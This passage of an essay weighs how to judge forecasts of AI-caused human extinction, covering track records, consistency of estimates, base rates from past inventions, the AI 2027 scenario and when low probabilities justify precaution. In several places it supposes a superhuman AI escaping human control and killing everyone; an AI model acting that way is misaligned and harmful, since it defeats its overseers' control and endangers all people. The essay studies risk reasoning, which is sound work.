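In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who helped to write AI 2027, cites remarks from 2019, 2022 and 2023 in which, on his reading, Pinker doubted that AI would become much more intelligent than it already was. Alexander answers that each generation of OpenAI's GPT models has been better than the last, that we should expect this to continue, and that nobody has a good argument for progress to stop just below human level. If his account is fair, it is a reason to trust Pinker less about how capable AI will become. It is weaker evidence about extinction, since someone can be wrong about AI's future abilities and still be right that it will not kill everyone.

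Narayanan and Kapoor argue that track records cannot be used to tell who is good at judging rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, it would take about 100 million forecasts to show that the first is better under one common scoring rule, and about a trillion under another. These figures are correct for that mixture of events, but a test made up only of rare events would need far fewer forecasts. Suppose that 500 events each have a true probability of one in 10,000. The second forecaster expects about five of them to happen. Most likely none will, and if his forecasts were right, the chance of that would be less than 1%. Such a test could show that a forecaster exaggerates small risks, but not whether the risk of extinction from AI is small.

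We can also check whether a person's answers to related questions are consistent. Suppose somebody gives superhuman AI an even chance of arriving by 2070, and a one in five chance of escaping control if it does. That implies a 10% chance of an uncontrolled superhuman AI. If they also put extinction by AI at one in 10,000, they must think such an AI has at most a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Perhaps they can defend that, but it is a strong claim, and it isn't obvious from the low total. Likewise, someone who puts extinction at 90% must be at least 90% sure of every step that extinction requires.

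Humanity's survival so far is evidence against assigning a high risk of extinction to every threatening invention. Freitas-Groff calculates how high the typical risk could have been while still leaving humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving until now. The limit is between about 5.5% and 49% per invention, depending on how he counts them. Anyone who assigns AI a much higher risk needs a reason why it differs from earlier inventions. People worried about AI do have one, since none of the earlier inventions could make plans.

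Nearer events can provide better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI's economic effects, or of its performance on tests, because forecasters who do well on some of these will probably do well on others. But the questions must be about something that matters. The forecasting site Metaculus gave a 96% probability that machines would match human intelligence before 2040, but the question defined intelligence by graduate examinations in mathematics, physics and computer science. AI 2027 also makes checkable predictions. Pinker notes that its authors had considered 2027 the most likely year, and that it was six weeks away when he wrote. However, the scenario puts the killing in mid-2030, so an uneventful 2027 would count against the predicted speed of events and only indirectly against the predicted ending.

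Suppose that each of a series of such events is three times as probable if AI is on course to cause extinction as if it is not. Two of them would bring someone who started at one in six past even odds. Someone who started at one in 10,000 would need nine independent events. Events on which the two sides disagree that much are hard to find, because many people who expect AI to become very capable do not expect it to kill anyone.

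### How much credence justifies precaution

What to do about a claim depends on the stakes as well as on how likely the claim is, and the maxim leaves out the stakes. Axios compares AI with an aircraft whose manufacturer's head of safety says there is a one in ten chance that the next generation will end in catastrophe. Nobody would board, although everybody would agree that the aircraft would probably be fine.

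A precaution that costs a thousandth of what extinction would destroy, and halves the risk, is worth taking if the probability of extinction is above one in 500. The general forecasters in the 2022 tournament, whose median was 0.38%, should take it, even though they think survival is about 260 times as probable as extinction. Someone who puts the probability at one in 10,000 should not. If the precaution costs only a millionth of what extinction would destroy, the threshold falls to one in 500,000 and both should take it. That conclusion holds for every prior in Freitas-Groff's range.

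In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues that a very large danger needs only a small probability to deserve attention, so people who want to dismiss it must meet an "exceedingly high" standard. He asks whether they have allowed for the chance that they are wrong. Ord and colleagues make the same allowance for any report that puts a risk close to zero. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy goes further in *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021), saying that developers must show that their systems are safe.

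These rules are about who should bear the consequences of a mistake. They are not evidence that extinction is more probable, and Homeland Security Newswire is right to object when people treat the severity of an outcome as evidence. In its own example, scientists working towards the atomic bomb in 1942 wondered whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They had no strong evidence that it would, but the outcome was so severe that even a low credence was enough to justify doing the calculations. These showed that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the bomb was tested three years later.

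It doesn't follow that every precaution is justified. If extinction counts as an infinite loss, any probability above zero justifies any sacrifice to prevent it, and under Cromwell's rule everyone's probability is above zero. The same reasoning would justify every other precaution against extinction, including ones that contradict each other. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of eternal reward makes it rational to believe in God. They prefer policies that help whether the risk is large or negligible. The reader who criticised them added that a policy should also do enough good if the risk is high.

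Knowing that the stakes are high is not enough to know whether a policy would raise or lower the risk. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that restricting AI would make extinction more likely, a higher probability of extinction strengthens the case against restrictions. Two people could both put the risk at 10% and still want opposite laws if they disagree about which laws would reduce it.

A forecast may also already assume that precautions will be taken. One reader of Hanania's article pointed out that some optimists probably expect governments to ban or restrict dangerous AI. Their low estimates are then no argument against restrictions, just as a low risk of impact from an asteroid we expect to deflect is no reason not to deflect it. Forecasters could avoid this confusion by giving one probability with the policy and one without it.

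Waiting for better evidence about AI can itself be dangerous. *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) observes that most ways of getting empirical evidence about the danger require building powerful AI, which increases the danger if it is real. By contrast, OPERA's physicists could remeasure their cables as often as they liked, and a wrong answer about neutrinos would have harmed nobody. Someone who refuses to act on AI until the evidence is extraordinary may have to wait until the dangerous system has been built.
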